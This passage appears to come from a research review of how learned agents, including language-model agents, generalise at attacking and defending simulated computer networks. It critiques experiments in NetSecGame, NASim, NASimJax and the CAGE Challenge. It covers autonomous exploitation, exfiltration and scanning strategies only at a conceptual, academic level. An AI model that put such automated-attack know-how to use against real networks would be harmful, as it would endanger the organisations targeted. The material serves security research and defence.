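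The agent won 250 of 263 episodes. In 12 of the 13 losses it reached the limit on invalid actions, often after repeating itself. The study reports the win rate as 95 ± 22% and takes the 22 as a sign that the agent is sensitive to chance events. However, any series of wins and losses with a 95% success rate has a standard deviation of about 22 points. The standard error of the win rate over 263 episodes is about 1.3 points.

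This agent trained on none of the six networks, so all of them were equally new to it. Its score shows that the sixth network can be solved from the information available, but not whether training on five address assignments prepares an agent for another. Other experiments test language models on a wider range of unfamiliar networks.

LLM-BERT keeps ReAct's first prompt and replaces the second with smaller models that need less compute. One model reads the analysis and selects the type of action. A separate model for each type then fills the blanks in a template with addresses, services or data. The researchers trained these models on actions that ReAct had taken in winning episodes on the five training networks.

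LLM-BERT won 52.2% of episodes on one training network and 51.6% on the new sixth network, so its win rate had almost no generalisation gap. However, its wins took 12.9 steps on the training network and 29.2 on the new one, and its average return fell from +12.5 to −6.5. The choice of training network may explain some of this difference, since it was the one on which ReAct had collected the most wins with the fewest useful actions.

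### Counting actions over time

A win rate cannot distinguish an agent that never gets past scanning from one that takes over the right server and then fails to copy the data. The researchers therefore recorded what each agent was doing at every step. Let $T_t$ be the set of episodes still running at step $t$, and $a_t^{\tau}$ the type of action taken at that step in episode $\tau$. The share of action type $a$ is

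$$P(a \mid t) = \frac{1}{|T_t|} \sum_{\tau \in T_t} \mathbb{1}\left[a_t^{\tau} = a\right]$$

If 400 episodes are still running at step 20 and the agent searches for services in 300 of them, the share for that action type is 75%. Plotting the shares for all five action types over 100 steps gives what the study calls a behavioural signature. A dotted line shows how many episodes are still running at each step.

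The random agent, which serves as a baseline, mostly scans in its early steps because exploits and exfiltration are not yet possible. Its signatures on a training network and on the sixth network look alike, so a trained agent whose signature changes between the two must be responding to something in the addresses or in how the simulator presents them.

ReAct and the concept-based agent went through the same phases on both networks, from discovery to exploitation to exfiltration. The concept-based agent kept scouting for longer, which fits its longer episodes. MAML scouted more on the new network, while the DQN, the DDQN and Reptile rarely got past scouting there. Ondřej and colleagues distinguish this failure from that of the language-model agents, which tended to have a sensible plan but got stuck repeating actions or choosing invalid ones.

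Signatures, however, record the type of each action but not its target, so scanning the right server looks the same as scanning a useless one. At late steps, they also describe only the episodes that have not yet succeeded. If an agent wins 95 of 100 episodes by step 60, every bar after that describes only the remaining five.

The researchers read each drop in the dotted line as a win, reasoning that an episode ends only with a win or at step 100. But LLM-BERT's losing episodes on the training network lasted 69 steps on average, so for that agent a drop can also be a loss. Its signatures also differed greatly between the two networks, with far more exfiltration on the new one, although its win rate was nearly the same. A changed signature is therefore a reason to examine an agent more closely, but does not by itself show that the agent performs worse.

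### Identical situations, separate clusters

To examine the DDQN's input, the researchers took states from the same scenario under four address ranges, converted each to an embedding with the language encoder, and plotted the embeddings in two dimensions using UMAP, a method designed to keep similar vectors close together. The plot shows four separate clusters, one for each address range. If the embeddings did not depend on the addresses, equivalent states would have overlapped.

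This is good evidence that addresses strongly affect the encoder's output. When the DDQN moves to a sixth range, its neural network receives vectors unlike any in training, and Ondřej and colleagues consider this the main reason the agent fails.

The plot does not rule out that the DDQN could have learned to ignore the difference. UMAP preserves neighbouring points better than distances between clusters, and the embeddings might still encode the stage of the attack in the same way in all four. The relevant experiment would be to replace the addresses in the text with neutral labels, retrain the agent and check whether it then wins on the sixth network. Even then, the one-output-per-action design would remain a possible cause unless the labels also fixed the order of the actions.

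A more basic problem is that the study contradicts itself about how well the DDQN did in training. The main results give it a 100% win rate in all five training environments, but the analysis of its signature gives it a win rate of zero on a training network. If the first figure is right, the generalisation gap is 100 percentage points. If the second is right, there is no gap, and the DDQN's score on the sixth network is not evidence about the effect of changing addresses. The DDQN's reported average return of −99 is also odd, because a timed-out episode should earn −110.

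Both win rates could be correct if they were measured at different times. The DDQN trained on the five networks one after another. It may have reached a 100% win rate on each network while training there, then lost that skill as training on later networks overwrote it, and so failed a final test on an early network. The study does not mention this possibility. Testing the finished agent on all five networks would show whether this happened.

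### Why memorised addresses cannot be the whole cause

The DQN's results are harder to reconcile with the study's main conclusion. None of the DQN's twelve inputs is an address, so renaming every host and changing nothing else doesn't affect the inputs or any value the neural network computes from them. Its policy is therefore invariant by definition, and it should do worse on the sixth network only by chance.

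Yet it seemed to lose nearly everything. As a check, the researchers also trained and tested the DQN on a single network.

| DQN version | Training | Win rate in training (%) | Tested on | Win rate in testing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One buffer | One network | 47.60 | Same network | 25.20 |
| One buffer | Five networks | 37.18 | Sixth network | 2.07 |
| Two buffers | One network | 51.53 | Same network | 35.40 |
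| Two buffers | Five networks | 34.55 | Sixth network | 2.47 |

The test scores differ by an average of 28 points, but the two scores in each comparison come from different agents, one trained for 1,000 episodes on one network and the other for 5,000 episodes across five. Ondřej and colleagues describe the difference as a failure to generalise and note that it occurs even without addresses in the input. Measuring the generalisation gap would require testing the second agent on a network it had trained on.

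The signatures include such a test for the version with one buffer. On a training network, it won less often than the random agent and about as often as it did on the sixth network. Its generalisation gap was therefore close to zero because the policy was bad everywhere, which is the problem Kirk and colleagues warn about. The remaining question is why training on five networks produced a worse policy than training on one, when the five should have looked identical to the agent.

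Part of the answer may be that testing turned off exploration. During training the agents sometimes acted at random, and those trained on five networks won more than a third of their episodes. Without random actions they won almost none. Even on a single network, turning off random actions lowered the win rate by 22 percentage points for one version and 16 for the other. The DQN with one buffer had few wins on the sixth network, and they took about ten steps. On the training network, its mix of actions stopped changing after step 18. This pattern suggests that the policy gets stuck, like the clothing classifier that kept repeating its first wrong guess.

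Exploration does not explain the difference between one network and five, since the agents did not explore during testing in either case. Two other hypotheses might explain it, but the study tested neither.

The first possible explanation is sequential training. The description of the DQN's training implies 1,000 episodes on each network in turn. For the DDQN, whose inputs change with the addresses, this could easily erase earlier learning. It is a weaker explanation for the DQN, because training on a network that looks the same as the last one should not erase what it learned. Sequential training would hurt the DQN only if the networks differ in some way that affects its inputs, or if it gets worse with longer training. Longer training could make it worse because Q-learning corrects its estimates using other estimates, so errors can build up. Training for 5,000 episodes on one network would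 test this.

The second hypothesis is that list order breaks ties. Twelve numbers are a coarse description, so two servers with the same number of services, the same number of connections and the same attack progress produce identical inputs and receive identical values. A program that selects the highest value usually returns the first of the tied candidates, so the order of the list decides which server the agent attacks.

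That order may depend on addresses. Stratosphere IPS's *General Utilities* documents the simulator's function for listing valid actions and includes its code. The function returns a set, which has no guaranteed order, and the actions in it contain addresses. When the addresses change, a program may read the same actions in a different order. On a single network, the agent could learn values that happen to work with that network's order. On five networks, there may be no values that work with every order, which would be consistent with the poor results on the training networks as well as on the sixth.

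It is unknown whether the DQN used this function. The order of a set can also change between two runs of a program on the same network, and if it did here, the agents trained on one network would have had the same trouble. The hypothesis can still be tested by shuffling the list before every choice. If it is correct, the single-network DQN's win rate should fall even though no address has changed.

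The concept-based agent is a second agent that does not see addresses but did worse when they changed. Four of its five training runs stopped when its win rate in tests without learning reached 95%, and the fifth ended after 230,000 episodes without reaching that level. On the sixth network it won 65.5%. Some of this fall of about 30 points probably reflects lucky test scores, because training stopped at the first score of 95%. Chance in the translation from concepts to hosts should not create a gap, because it affects both networks equally. The numbers in the concept names are one possible cause. Each host's name includes a description and a number that distinguishes it from similar hosts, and the study does not explain how the agent assigns the number. If the numbers follow the order of the addresses, the concepts still contain an identifier.

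The experiment shows that removing addresses from the input does not guarantee that an agent will succeed on a network with new addresses. It gives weaker support to the claim that agents fail because they memorise addresses. The main evidence for that claim is the DDQN's result, which supports it only if the 100% training score is the correct one.

### One held-out assignment and unequal agents

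The researchers tested every agent on the same sixth set of addresses. Running more episodes there makes the score for that set more precise, but doesn't show how much scores vary between sets. They may vary a good deal, since ReAct's performance differed substantially among the five training networks even though it had trained on none of them. Ondřej and colleagues suggest that new addresses change the wording and order of the options in its prompt. Some agents might have ranked differently on another held-out set, for instance the concept-based agent and LLM-BERT, which were 14 points apart.

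The agents also had different advantages. The DDQN received the full list of actions, MAML and Reptile practised on the test network, and the concept-based agent relied on rules written by people who know how attacks work. ReAct drew on whatever gpt-oss-120b had learned from its training text, and it needs far more computation per decision than a small neural network. The researchers acknowledge all this and compare complete designs without crediting the results to any single component. Their experiment left out the designs that Janisch and colleagues built to treat all hosts alike, which would have tested invariance more directly.

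Testing on many sets of addresses has since become easier. According to Stratosphere IPS's *Configuration*, NetSecGame can assign new addresses at the start of every episode while keeping the topology. Stratosphere IPS's *NetSecGame v0.2.0* announces that an agent can also request a particular assignment by its seed, the number that determines the random draw. Researchers could train every agent on the same few hundred assignments and test it on the same hundred held-out ones.

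Changing the addresses can also change the task. In the Stratosphere Laboratory's published code, an agent starts out knowing its own network and the networks with the next higher and next lower addresses, if these are private. If a new assignment gave the server network a non-adjacent address, the agent would no longer know about it at the start, and the attack would be harder. The current version avoids this by preserving the distances between the addresses of private networks.

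It also keeps each host's position within its network wherever it can, so a server whose address ended in 2 will normally still have an address ending in 2. An agent that had memorised only the last number of the right server's address could therefore pass a test on a hundred new assignments. To detect this, researchers would have to shuffle the hosts within each network too.

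## Training on many generated networks

If agents fail because they have seen too few networks, training them on more should help. Four studies tried this with increasingly varied training scenarios: five hosts in different orders, one host in different configurations, whole networks of five to eight hosts, and networks of up to 40 hosts.

### Reordering five hosts

Becker, Reti and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing*, added new kinds of action to NASim and built three scenarios, each with an attacker and four other hosts. In scenario A, the attacker can take over three hosts by exploiting their services. In B, it picks up login details from network traffic, and in C, it finds them on one host and uses them on another. In early tests with a single fixed layout, the agents memorized the attack and skipped the scans, much as in Schwartz's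 tests.

To prevent this, the researchers put the four hosts in every order, which gave 4! = 24 versions of each scenario and 72 in total. They needed the reordered versions because these agents read hosts by position. A policy invariant to host order would have needed only one version of each scenario.

How well the agents did depended heavily on the learning algorithm. DQN could solve a single version, but it could not solve two with any of the 384 combinations of settings the researchers tried. Becker and colleagues suspect that each switch to another version undid what the neural network had learned. Tabular Q-learning solved all 24 versions of scenario A, but only 14 of B and 16 of C. The best method was A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a policy-gradient method in which many copies of the agent train in different environments at once and share what they learn. It solved all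 24 versions of each scenario. Training one A3C agent on all 72 versions took much longer. None of 1,296 combinations of settings came close to solving them all within 8 million steps, but when the researchers continued training the 12 best for 200 million steps, one solved all 72.

The researchers ran the held-out test on one scenario at a time, not on all 72 versions together. They began with 12 versions for training and 12 for testing. Whenever the agent failed on even one of the 24, they moved one version from the test set to the training set and trained again.

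| Scenario | Versions in training | Versions held out | Distinct networks among the 24 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| B | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| C | 18 | 6 | 12 |

The final agents solved every held-out version, but this was the condition for stopping. A stricter test would have fixed the split in advance. Scenarios B and C have a further problem because each contains two empty hosts. Swapping these hosts changes nothing, so every network appears twice among the 24 versions. If the researchers split the versions at random, the probability that a held-out version's duplicate was in the training set was 12/23 (52%) in B and 18/23 (78%) in C.

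Scenario A is the most informative of the three because it has no twins. It is also the scenario in which the agent needed the most training versions. During training, the agent sometimes solved a held-out version and later lost the ability. Becker and colleagues saw clear overfitting after a million steps in a run with 22 training versions.

The experiment therefore shows that A3C can fill in a few missing orders of four hosts after seeing most of them. That approach cannot work for larger networks, since nobody can train on 83% of the 21 trillion orders of 16 hosts. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that their agents handle only the number of hosts and the set of actions they trained with, and that 72 environments are too few for broader generalisation. The agents' solutions were also not always efficient. In scenario A, the agent trained on all 72 versions took 22.3 actions on average,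 while a hand-written decision tree took 17.5 and the minimum was nine.

### Varying the configuration of one host

*Mind the Gap* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) varied the configuration of hosts. Its method, GAP, attacks virtual machines one at a time, each with one known weakness, so there is no topology to learn. Two machines with the same weakness can differ in their operating system, their other services and the ports those services listen on. An agent that relies on such details may fail when they change.

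GAP first trains an agent with PPO on one virtual machine for 500 episodes. A pretrained language encoder turns the text of the agent's scan results into numerical observations. GAP saves the scan results as a simulated copy of the machine. It then gives the copy and a description of the weakness to a language model, GLM-4, which writes variants with different ports, services, operating systems and web page details. Human experts check that the variants are plausible. This is a form of domain randomisation, with a language model in place of a random generator. Finally, the agent trains on the variants with MAML, the meta-learning method that Ondřej and colleagues later tested in NetSecGame.

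The researchers trained a separate agent this way for each of 20 weaknesses, then tested every agent on three new configurations of its machine without further learning. They compared GAP with ordinary PPO and with April, their earlier method for handling large numbers of actions. Compromising a machine earned a reward of 1,000.

| Method | Trained on | Generalisation gap (reward) | Success on new configurations (%) |
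|---|---|---|---|
| April | Original machine | 990 | 14 |
| PPO | Original machine | 624 | 44 |
| GAP | Original machine and 3 variants | 172 | 83 |
| GAP | Original machine and 5 variants | 52 | 92 |
| GAP | Original machine and 8 variants | 61 | 91 |

Five variants is far fewer than the thousands of levels that agents needed in CoinRun, perhaps partly because the test was easier. Each agent faced only one weakness, so the right exploit was the same in training and testing. A policy that ignored its scan results and always chose that exploit would have passed, provided the action still worked on the new configuration. The agents evidently learned from the variants not to be misled by irrelevant details, but the result does not show that they learned to recognise a weakness from a scan. Training one agent on all 20 weaknesses and then changing the configurations would test that.

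Meta-learning's contribution is also unclear. MAML prepares an agent for further learning, but this test allowed none. Ordinary PPO training on the same five variants might have done as well, but Zhou and colleagues did not include it in the comparison.

In a separate experiment, trained agents continued training on machines with a different weakness. Training took an average of 4,045 seconds from scratch, 2,429 seconds with GAP and 3,129 seconds with April. Some of the reduction may come from scanning, which earned the same rewards on every machine.

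### A new network for every episode

Simon and colleagues introduced StochNASim, an extension of NASim, in 2025. It replaces the whole network at the start of each episode. The new network has five to eight hosts with newly sampled operating systems, services and processes. The agent has to gain full control of two sensitive hosts.

The researchers tested whether this variety matters by training the same type of agent in two ways, five times each, for a million steps. One group cycled through four fixed networks, one of each size, while the other trained on a new network in every episode. The first group earned an average reward of 195 on its four training networks but failed badly on 100 new ones. The second group earned 167 both in training and on new networks, so it had no measurable generalisation gap.

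This comparison is cleaner than the others because the learning method stayed the same and only the supply of networks changed. Simon and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that scanning a given host in a fixed network always returns the same result. An agent can therefore memorise which action follows which observation, without learning to combine what its scans reveal. The 28-point gap between 195 and 167 may simply come from having to explore unfamiliar networks.

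However, the new networks came from the same generator as the training networks, and the agents seem to have learned one of its regularities. Almost every version of the agent earned its highest average reward on networks with seven hosts, not on smaller ones. The generator puts one host in the exposed subnet, one in the sensitive subnet and up to five in each user subnet. The seventh host therefore always fills the first user subnet, and an eighth changes the topology by adding another subnet. Simon and colleagues suggest that agents learned to give the seventh host priority when looking for their final targets. If so, the agents learned a shortcut that works on millions of unseen networks but would fail if the rule for filling subnets changed.

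### Different strategies behind similar scores

StochNASim reports only the result of the latest action. It also shows a zero both for a service that a scan has ruled out and for one that the agent has never scanned for. An agent without memory has no record of earlier results, so Simon and colleagues compared five versions of PPO with different approaches to memory. They tried 250 combinations of settings for each version, then trained each version's best combination in five runs of five million steps each.

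| Version of PPO | What it remembers | Strategy it learned |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing beyond the latest observation | An even mix of all actions, with by far the most steps |
| Frame stacking | A fixed number of recent observations | Tried exploits in turn, but chose escalations that fitted what it had found |
| Augmented observations | Everything it has found in the episode | Scanned, then chose a fitting exploit and escalation |
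| LSTM | A summary that a recurrent neural network learns to keep | Scanned, but took almost twice as many steps as the best versions |
| Transformer-XL | Past observations, which it learns to weigh | Never scanned; tried every exploit, then every escalation |

The simplest form of memory won. Augmented observations work like a tester's notes. The agent receives the latest observation $O_t$ together with a record of earlier findings, which the program updates by taking the larger value for every entry:

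$$O^{\text{aug}}_t = \max\left(O^{\text{aug}}_{t-1},\, O_t\right)$$

Once a scan changes an entry from 0 to 1, it stays at 1 for the rest of the episode. This agent earned the highest reward, and its reward levelled off after about one million steps, compared with two million for Transformer-XL and four million for the remaining versions. Keeping these entries works because a host's software doesn't change during an episode. They would go out of date in a network where hosts shut down or firewall rules change.

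The agents' different strategies were hard to detect from the number of steps they took. The versions with frame stacking, augmented observations and Transformer-XL all finished in 15 to 20 steps on average, though their rewards ranged from about 140 to 180. The researchers therefore ran the best agent of each type on the same 50 networks and counted its actions by type. They then picked one representative episode for each agent and listed its actions in order, marking which had succeeded. The counts showed that the Transformer-XL agent hardly scanned at all, and the sequences showed it trying one exploit after another until something worked.

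Guessing could compete with scanning in StochNASim because it takes slightly fewer steps on average, although its total cost is considerably higher. StochNASim had two operating systems and two services, which makes four possible exploits. If a host runs one of the two services, exactly one of the four fits. Ignoring the 10% of exploits that fail by chance, guessing takes 2.5 attempts on average at a cost of 3 each, for a total of 7.5. An agent that scans for the operating system and the service, then chooses the right exploit, takes three steps at a total cost of 1 + 1 + 3 = 5.

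With ten services instead of two, guessing would take 10.5 attempts at a total cost of 31.5, while the scanning agent's cost would remain 5. Guessing works on every network that StochNASim can generate, so it has no generalisation gap there, but it becomes increasingly inefficient as the number of exploits grows. Testing on held-out networks from the same generator cannot reveal this weakness, but the action sequences show it clearly. However, each detailed sequence covers only one episode, which the researchers selected.

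### How NASimJax generates networks

The following year, Simon and colleagues moved on to networks of 16, 26 and 40 hosts. The NASimJax simulator runs on graphics processors at four million steps a second, about 80 times as fast as NASim. This speed makes it practical to train on millions of networks.

Its generator first scatters a fixed number of hosts at random over a fixed number of subnets. One subnet represents the internet and holds only the attacker's machine. Another is the demilitarised zone (DMZ), the buffer between the internet and the internal subnets. Each host receives an operating system and a random selection of exploitable services and processes, and has a fixed chance of being sensitive. If a subnet then has no host with an exploitable service, the generator adds one. It also ensures that every sensitive host has at least one exploitable service and one exploitable process.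 Finally, it connects the subnets. The internet connects only to the DMZ, and the topology density $t_d$ controls how likely any other two subnets are to be connected.

Connections run in one direction, so some subnets may be unreachable, and their hosts then have no effect on the episode. A 26-host network can therefore present a problem with only a few hosts or nearly all 26, and the density determines which is more common. As a rough estimate, suppose that $t_d$ is the probability of each connection. A 26-host network has eight internal subnets, so at the lowest density of 0.04, the DMZ connects to none of them in $0.96^8$ = 72% of networks. At the highest density of 0.20, the share falls to $0.80^8$ = 17%.

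### Choosing which networks to train on

The simplest way to use such a generator is domain randomisation, which gives the agent a new network every episode and doesn't deliberately repeat any. The agent sees a wide variety of networks, but its performance doesn't affect how hard they are. If most of them are beyond its ability, it learns very little from most episodes.

Prioritised level replay (PLR) stores up to 10,000 networks and replays those from which the agent still seems able to learn. At each turn, it either draws a new network or replays a stored one. After the agent has played a network, PLR estimates the policy's regret there (its shortfall from the best possible return). That return is usually unknown, so one common estimate uses the highest return the agent has achieved on that network instead. High regret suggests that the network is solvable but not yet solved, while easy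 and unsolvable networks both score low.

PLR ranks the stored networks by estimated regret and replays network $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = (1-\omega)\,\frac{\mathrm{rank}(i)^{-1/\beta}}{\sum_j \mathrm{rank}(j)^{-1/\beta}} + \omega\, P_{\text{stale}}(i)$$

where $P_{\text{stale}}$ favours networks that the agent has not played for a while, so that their scores do not become outdated. The temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly rank matters. With $\beta = 2$, a value that the researchers used for 26 hosts, the first term is ten times as large for the top network as for the one ranked hundredth. Ordinary PLR updates the policy on new and replayed networks alike. A variant called robust PLR uses new networks only to estimate their regret and learns from replays alone.

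ACCEL extends this scheme by making small edits to networks from the store. The edited versions can enter the store if their regret is high enough. In NASimJax, an edit adds or removes a service or a process, changes an operating system, moves the sensitive label to another host, or switches a connection between subnets on or off. The simulator then repairs the network if the edits have made the goal unreachable. Over many rounds, simple networks can grow into complicated ones at roughly the pace the agent improves.

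### Sparse training networks transferred best

For each network size, Simon and colleagues trained agents at low, medium and high densities. They then tested every agent at five densities, using 50 held-out networks for each. They ran the experiment with ordinary PPO, whose input already includes a record of past findings, and again with a version that adds an LSTM memory.

With 16 hosts, neither the method nor the training density made much difference. With 26 and 40 hosts, agents trained at the lowest density had the highest average scores at every test density, including densities well above the one they trained on. This held for all four methods, with and without the LSTM.

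Training at the highest density hurt all the methods, domain randomisation most of all. With 26 hosts, domain randomisation solved an average of about 29% of the test networks, or 19% with the LSTM, while PLR, robust PLR and ACCEL all stayed above 90% with the LSTM. With 40 hosts, ACCEL also did poorly, solving about 31% with the LSTM, compared with 72% for PLR and 55% for robust PLR. Simon and colleagues point out that ACCEL needs some networks the agent can already solve as starting points for its edits, and a generator that produces mostly hard networks supplies few of them.

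They explain the benefit of sparse training in a similar way. A sparse distribution contains many small problems and a few large ones, so the agent can learn the basic steps on the small ones before it has to combine them on the large ones. PLR creates the same effect by replaying suitable networks. The team attributed PLR's advantage at high density specifically to replaying networks with fewer active hosts in an earlier version of the study, from May 2026.

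Another possible reason is that small networks take fewer steps to solve. The researchers gave every agent the same number of steps for a given network size, so agents trained on sparse networks probably completed more episodes, saw more networks and collected more rewards. Giving all agents the same number of episodes would show how much this matters.

To save training time, the researchers blocked actions that could not work, including exploits that do not match the target's operating system and services. As they describe it, the block depends on what the host really runs, not on what the agent has scanned. The agent therefore has little need to scan a host before attacking it, because the list of permitted actions already shows which exploits match the host. It still has to discover hosts, choose among them and find its way through the subnets. High scores in NASimJax are evidence that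 these skills transfer, but not that the agent has learned to investigate an unfamiliar host.

### Failure to learn or overfitting

A score of 29% on held-out networks could mean that an agent has overfitted, or that it never learned to attack any network well. The 40-host baseline is an example of the second case. Simon and colleagues trained agents with domain randomisation at medium density and tested them on new networks of the same density. After a billion steps, PPO solved about 15% and PQN, a version of Q-learning designed for many parallel simulations, about 37%. An episode lasts at most 500 steps, so each agent had trained on at least two million networks, with almost no repeats. The test networks came from the same source, so the agents can't have done much better in training. They had failed to learn, and Simon and colleagues say that neither result amounts to a meaningful policy.

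The 26-host result is harder to interpret because it is an average over five densities. An agent that had overfitted to dense networks could solve all the networks at the training density and 11% of those at the other four, which would also average about 29%. An agent that had never learned the task would do badly at all five. The densely trained agent's score on new dense networks would help distinguish these cases. A high score there and a low one on sparse networks would mean that it had learned something specific to dense topologies, while low scores on both would mean that training had failed. The sparsely trained agent's score on the same dense networks is also needed, because it shows that an agent of this type can solve them.

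Several observations suggest a failure to learn. Under the rough assumption about density above, an agent that could solve only the networks in which the DMZ leads nowhere would average 40% across the five densities. Domain randomisation scored lower, even though about one in six of its training networks would have been of this simple kind. In the earlier version of the study, PPO also learned more when it first chose a host and then an action for that host, instead of choosing from a single list of 416 actions. At medium density, this raised the share of solved 26-host networks from 66% to 82%. The test networks came from the same distribution as the training networks, so difficulty in learning held agents back even without a change in distribution.

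PLR's success at the same density shows that the dense generator produces enough suitable networks to learn from. But PLR also changes the mixture of networks on which the agent trains, so it could help with either problem, and its success is only limited evidence of which one was present.

If dense training causes overfitting, the remedy is a wider range of densities, since more dense networks of the same kind won't help. If the agent instead fails to learn, a longer run, an easier start or a better way of choosing actions might be enough. Simon and colleagues advise training on sparse networks even when the agent will later face dense ones. Their results support this for the methods and training budgets they tested, but an agent with enough time to master dense networks might not need sparse training.

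### What random generators leave out

NASimJax leaves out defenders, detection and data theft, and its networks do not change during an episode. Neither more computing power nor more generated networks would fix these omissions. For example, without any risk of detection, training does not reward agents for choosing a quiet attack over a noisy one, however many topologies it includes.

Random generation also removes patterns that a human tester would use. In NASimJax, every host is equally likely to be sensitive, so a host's software does not indicate whether it holds valuable data. In a company, a database server is more likely to hold valuable data than a printer, but an agent trained on purely random networks cannot learn this rule because it would earn no reward there. Random generation therefore keeps the agent from learning true regularities as well as false ones. NASimJax can make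 hosts in the same subnet resemble one another, as they often do when one administrator sets them up, but it still connects subnets at random, whereas people usually plan real networks around departments and functions.

The guarantee that every network is solvable is also unrealistic. It makes scores comparable, since any failure is due to the agent, but it also means that the agent never encounters a well-protected network. The agent therefore cannot learn when to give up, and it may learn to rely on the repairs. For example, every subnet contains at least one host with an exploitable service, so an agent that has found every host but one in a subnet to be secure can safely infer that the last one is vulnerable.

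Newer generators try to start from real data. C-CyberBattleSim uses it for the weaknesses on each host, and Adewunmi's *TIE Grammar* uses it for the topology. A grammar here is a set of rules for building a network step by step, such as attaching a certain type of device to another, and each rule has a probability. Adewunmi estimates these probabilities from records of the network at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The generator builds a valid topology, then assigns capabilities to the devices. A separate model, the Technique Inference Engine, determines how an attack can proceed by predicting which techniques attackers are likely to combine.

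Networks generated this way should be more plausible than independent random draws, but they inherit the peculiarities of their source. An agent trained on networks from a grammar fitted to one laboratory may learn how that laboratory arranges its devices. The model of attacks is also far from accurate, scoring 0.18 on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect. Adewunmi's summary reports no results for agents trained on these networks. A useful first experiment would train one group of agents on them and another on random networks of the same size, then test both on a different organisation's network.

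## Defending agents that fail on new networks

A defending agent watches a simulated network under attack and tries to drive the intruder out, for example by wiping a host and restoring it from a clean copy. Researchers train these agents much like attack agents, and both fail on new networks in similar ways. Several of the defence experiments are useful because they changed one thing at a time.

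An attacker has to find hosts by scanning, whereas a defender normally starts with a list of the hosts it protects and often a map of their connections. The defender is mainly unsure which hosts the intruder controls. Its return depends on both the network $g$ and the attacker's policy $\rho$, so a defending policy $\pi$ has an expected return $R(\pi, g, \rho)$. The defender can overfit to either $g$ or $\rho$, and a test can change one or both.

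### Changed networks and slower attackers

Much of the evidence comes from the second CAGE Challenge, a public competition built on CybORG in 2022. Its network has 13 hosts in three subnets. The attacker starts on a user's machine and tries to reach an operational server. Of the two scripted attackers, B-Line follows the shortest route to the server, while Meander takes over a whole subnet before moving to the next. The defender loses points for compromised hosts and for each restoration, so the best possible score is 0.

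The standard interface describes each host with four bits, two for suspicious activity and two for the attacker's level of access. It joins the bits for all 13 hosts into a vector of 52 entries, a slot-based input like the one in NASimEmu.

Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond CAGE*, tested their competition agents on three changed networks. Two had the same hosts in a different order within some subnets, and the third had extra connections from one subnet to two hosts in another. The researchers also tested the agents against a new attacker that was less efficient than the ones used in training. The agents did worse in both kinds of test. The second result is stronger evidence of overfitting, because a less efficient attacker should make the task easier.

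King and colleagues later slowed both scripted attackers, B-Line and Meander, by making them do nothing half the time, and tested Cardiff University's winning entry against them. The entry has a separate policy for each attacker and uses a hand-written rule to decide which one it is facing. Against the slowed Meander, it chose the B-Line policy, and its penalties rose about twentyfold in the worst case.

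King and colleagues' own agent did about as well as before against the slow attackers, or better, which they credit to its use of the network's graph. But its ability to cope with new attackers evidently didn't extend to new host orders. The agent still read the hosts in a fixed order, and when the researchers shuffled that order, its score fell from −57 to −1,951, close to the −1,999 of an agent acting at random.

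### How messages pass between hosts

A graph-based agent can do without the fixed order. It represents hosts as nodes and their connections as edges, and it computes a vector $h_v$ for each host $v$ that gradually takes in information from nearby hosts. *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks*, by Nyberg and Johnson, describes a simple version. In round $l$ the program updates every host as follows:

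$$m_v = \max_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} \phi_{\text{msg}}\bigl(h_u^{l-1}\bigr), \qquad h_v^{l} = h_v^{l-1} + \phi_{\text{agg}}\bigl(h_v^{l-1}, m_v\bigr)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours, and $\phi_{\text{msg}}$ and $\phi_{\text{agg}}$ are small neural networks. The program turns each neighbour's vector into a message, keeps the largest value of each component across the messages, and uses the result to update $h_v$. After the last round, another small neural network gives each host a score. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, the agent picks a host, and a final neural network picks the command to run on it.

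In an invented example, four nodes sit in a row: a user's machine A, a router, server B and server C. The intruder controls A. Each node starts with the number 1 if it is compromised and 0 if not. In each round, every node adds half of the largest number among its neighbours to its own number.

| Round | Machine A | Router | Server B | Server C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
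| 2 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.625 | 0.75 | 0.125 |

Neither server is compromised, but after two rounds their vectors differ because B is nearer to the intruder, so an agent can learn to protect B first. Information about the intruder moves one link per round, so it takes three rounds to reach C. Adding many more rounds doesn't necessarily help, because all the hosts' vectors may become too similar to tell apart.

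As in the invariant model tested in NASimEmu, all hosts share the same weights and their order doesn't affect the maximum. Let $X$ hold the hosts' features, one row per host, and let $A$ be the table of connections. If a permutation matrix $P$ reorders the hosts, the final vectors $H$ satisfy

$$H(PX,\, PAP^{\top}) = P\,H(X, A)$$

so each host keeps its vector, and therefore its score, when it moves. The calculation also works for any number of hosts.

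Performance can still depend on network size. King and colleagues warn that an agent which sums over all hosts may have trouble on a network much larger than its training network, so they use an average or a maximum instead. Invariance also means that two hosts with the same features and identical surroundings always get the same score, even if one matters more.

### One general policy or a specialist for each network

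Nyberg and Johnson made seven versions of the CAGE 2 network by removing hosts one at a time. They trained their graph-based agents on the middle version only and tested them on all seven. A standard neural network can't accept a different number of hosts, so they trained a new one for every version. The table shows the percentage of penalty-free episodes for the standard neural networks and for the best graph-based agent on this measure, which used four rounds of messages. The node counts appear to include routers.

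| Nodes | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 (training) | 12 | 11 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One graph-based agent | 10 | 4 | 44 | 34 | 0 | 34 | 89 |
| Standard network, retrained each time | 49 | 0 | 77 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The graph-based agent averages 31% and the specialists 39%, which Nyberg and Johnson interpret as a trade-off between generalisation and specialisation. However, the graph-based agent was 16 points behind on the version where both had trained, and only about 8 points behind on the other six (30% against 38%). Most of its shortfall therefore seems to come from learning the task less well, and little from overfitting to 13 nodes. The versions differ in difficulty, though, and they are all the same network with a few hosts missing.

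Retraining was quick here. Each specialist used a standard neural network and took about four minutes to train, so all seven together took less time than the one general, graph-based agent, which took about 40 minutes. The general agent's advantage is that it keeps working when a host joins or leaves the network.

The researchers also had to simplify the game by removing the defender's decoy actions, which work only on certain operating systems, and the host where the attacker starts, which the defender can't clean. In the standard input, only a host's position in the list indicates its operating system or whether the attacker starts there, so an invariant agent needs that information in some other form.

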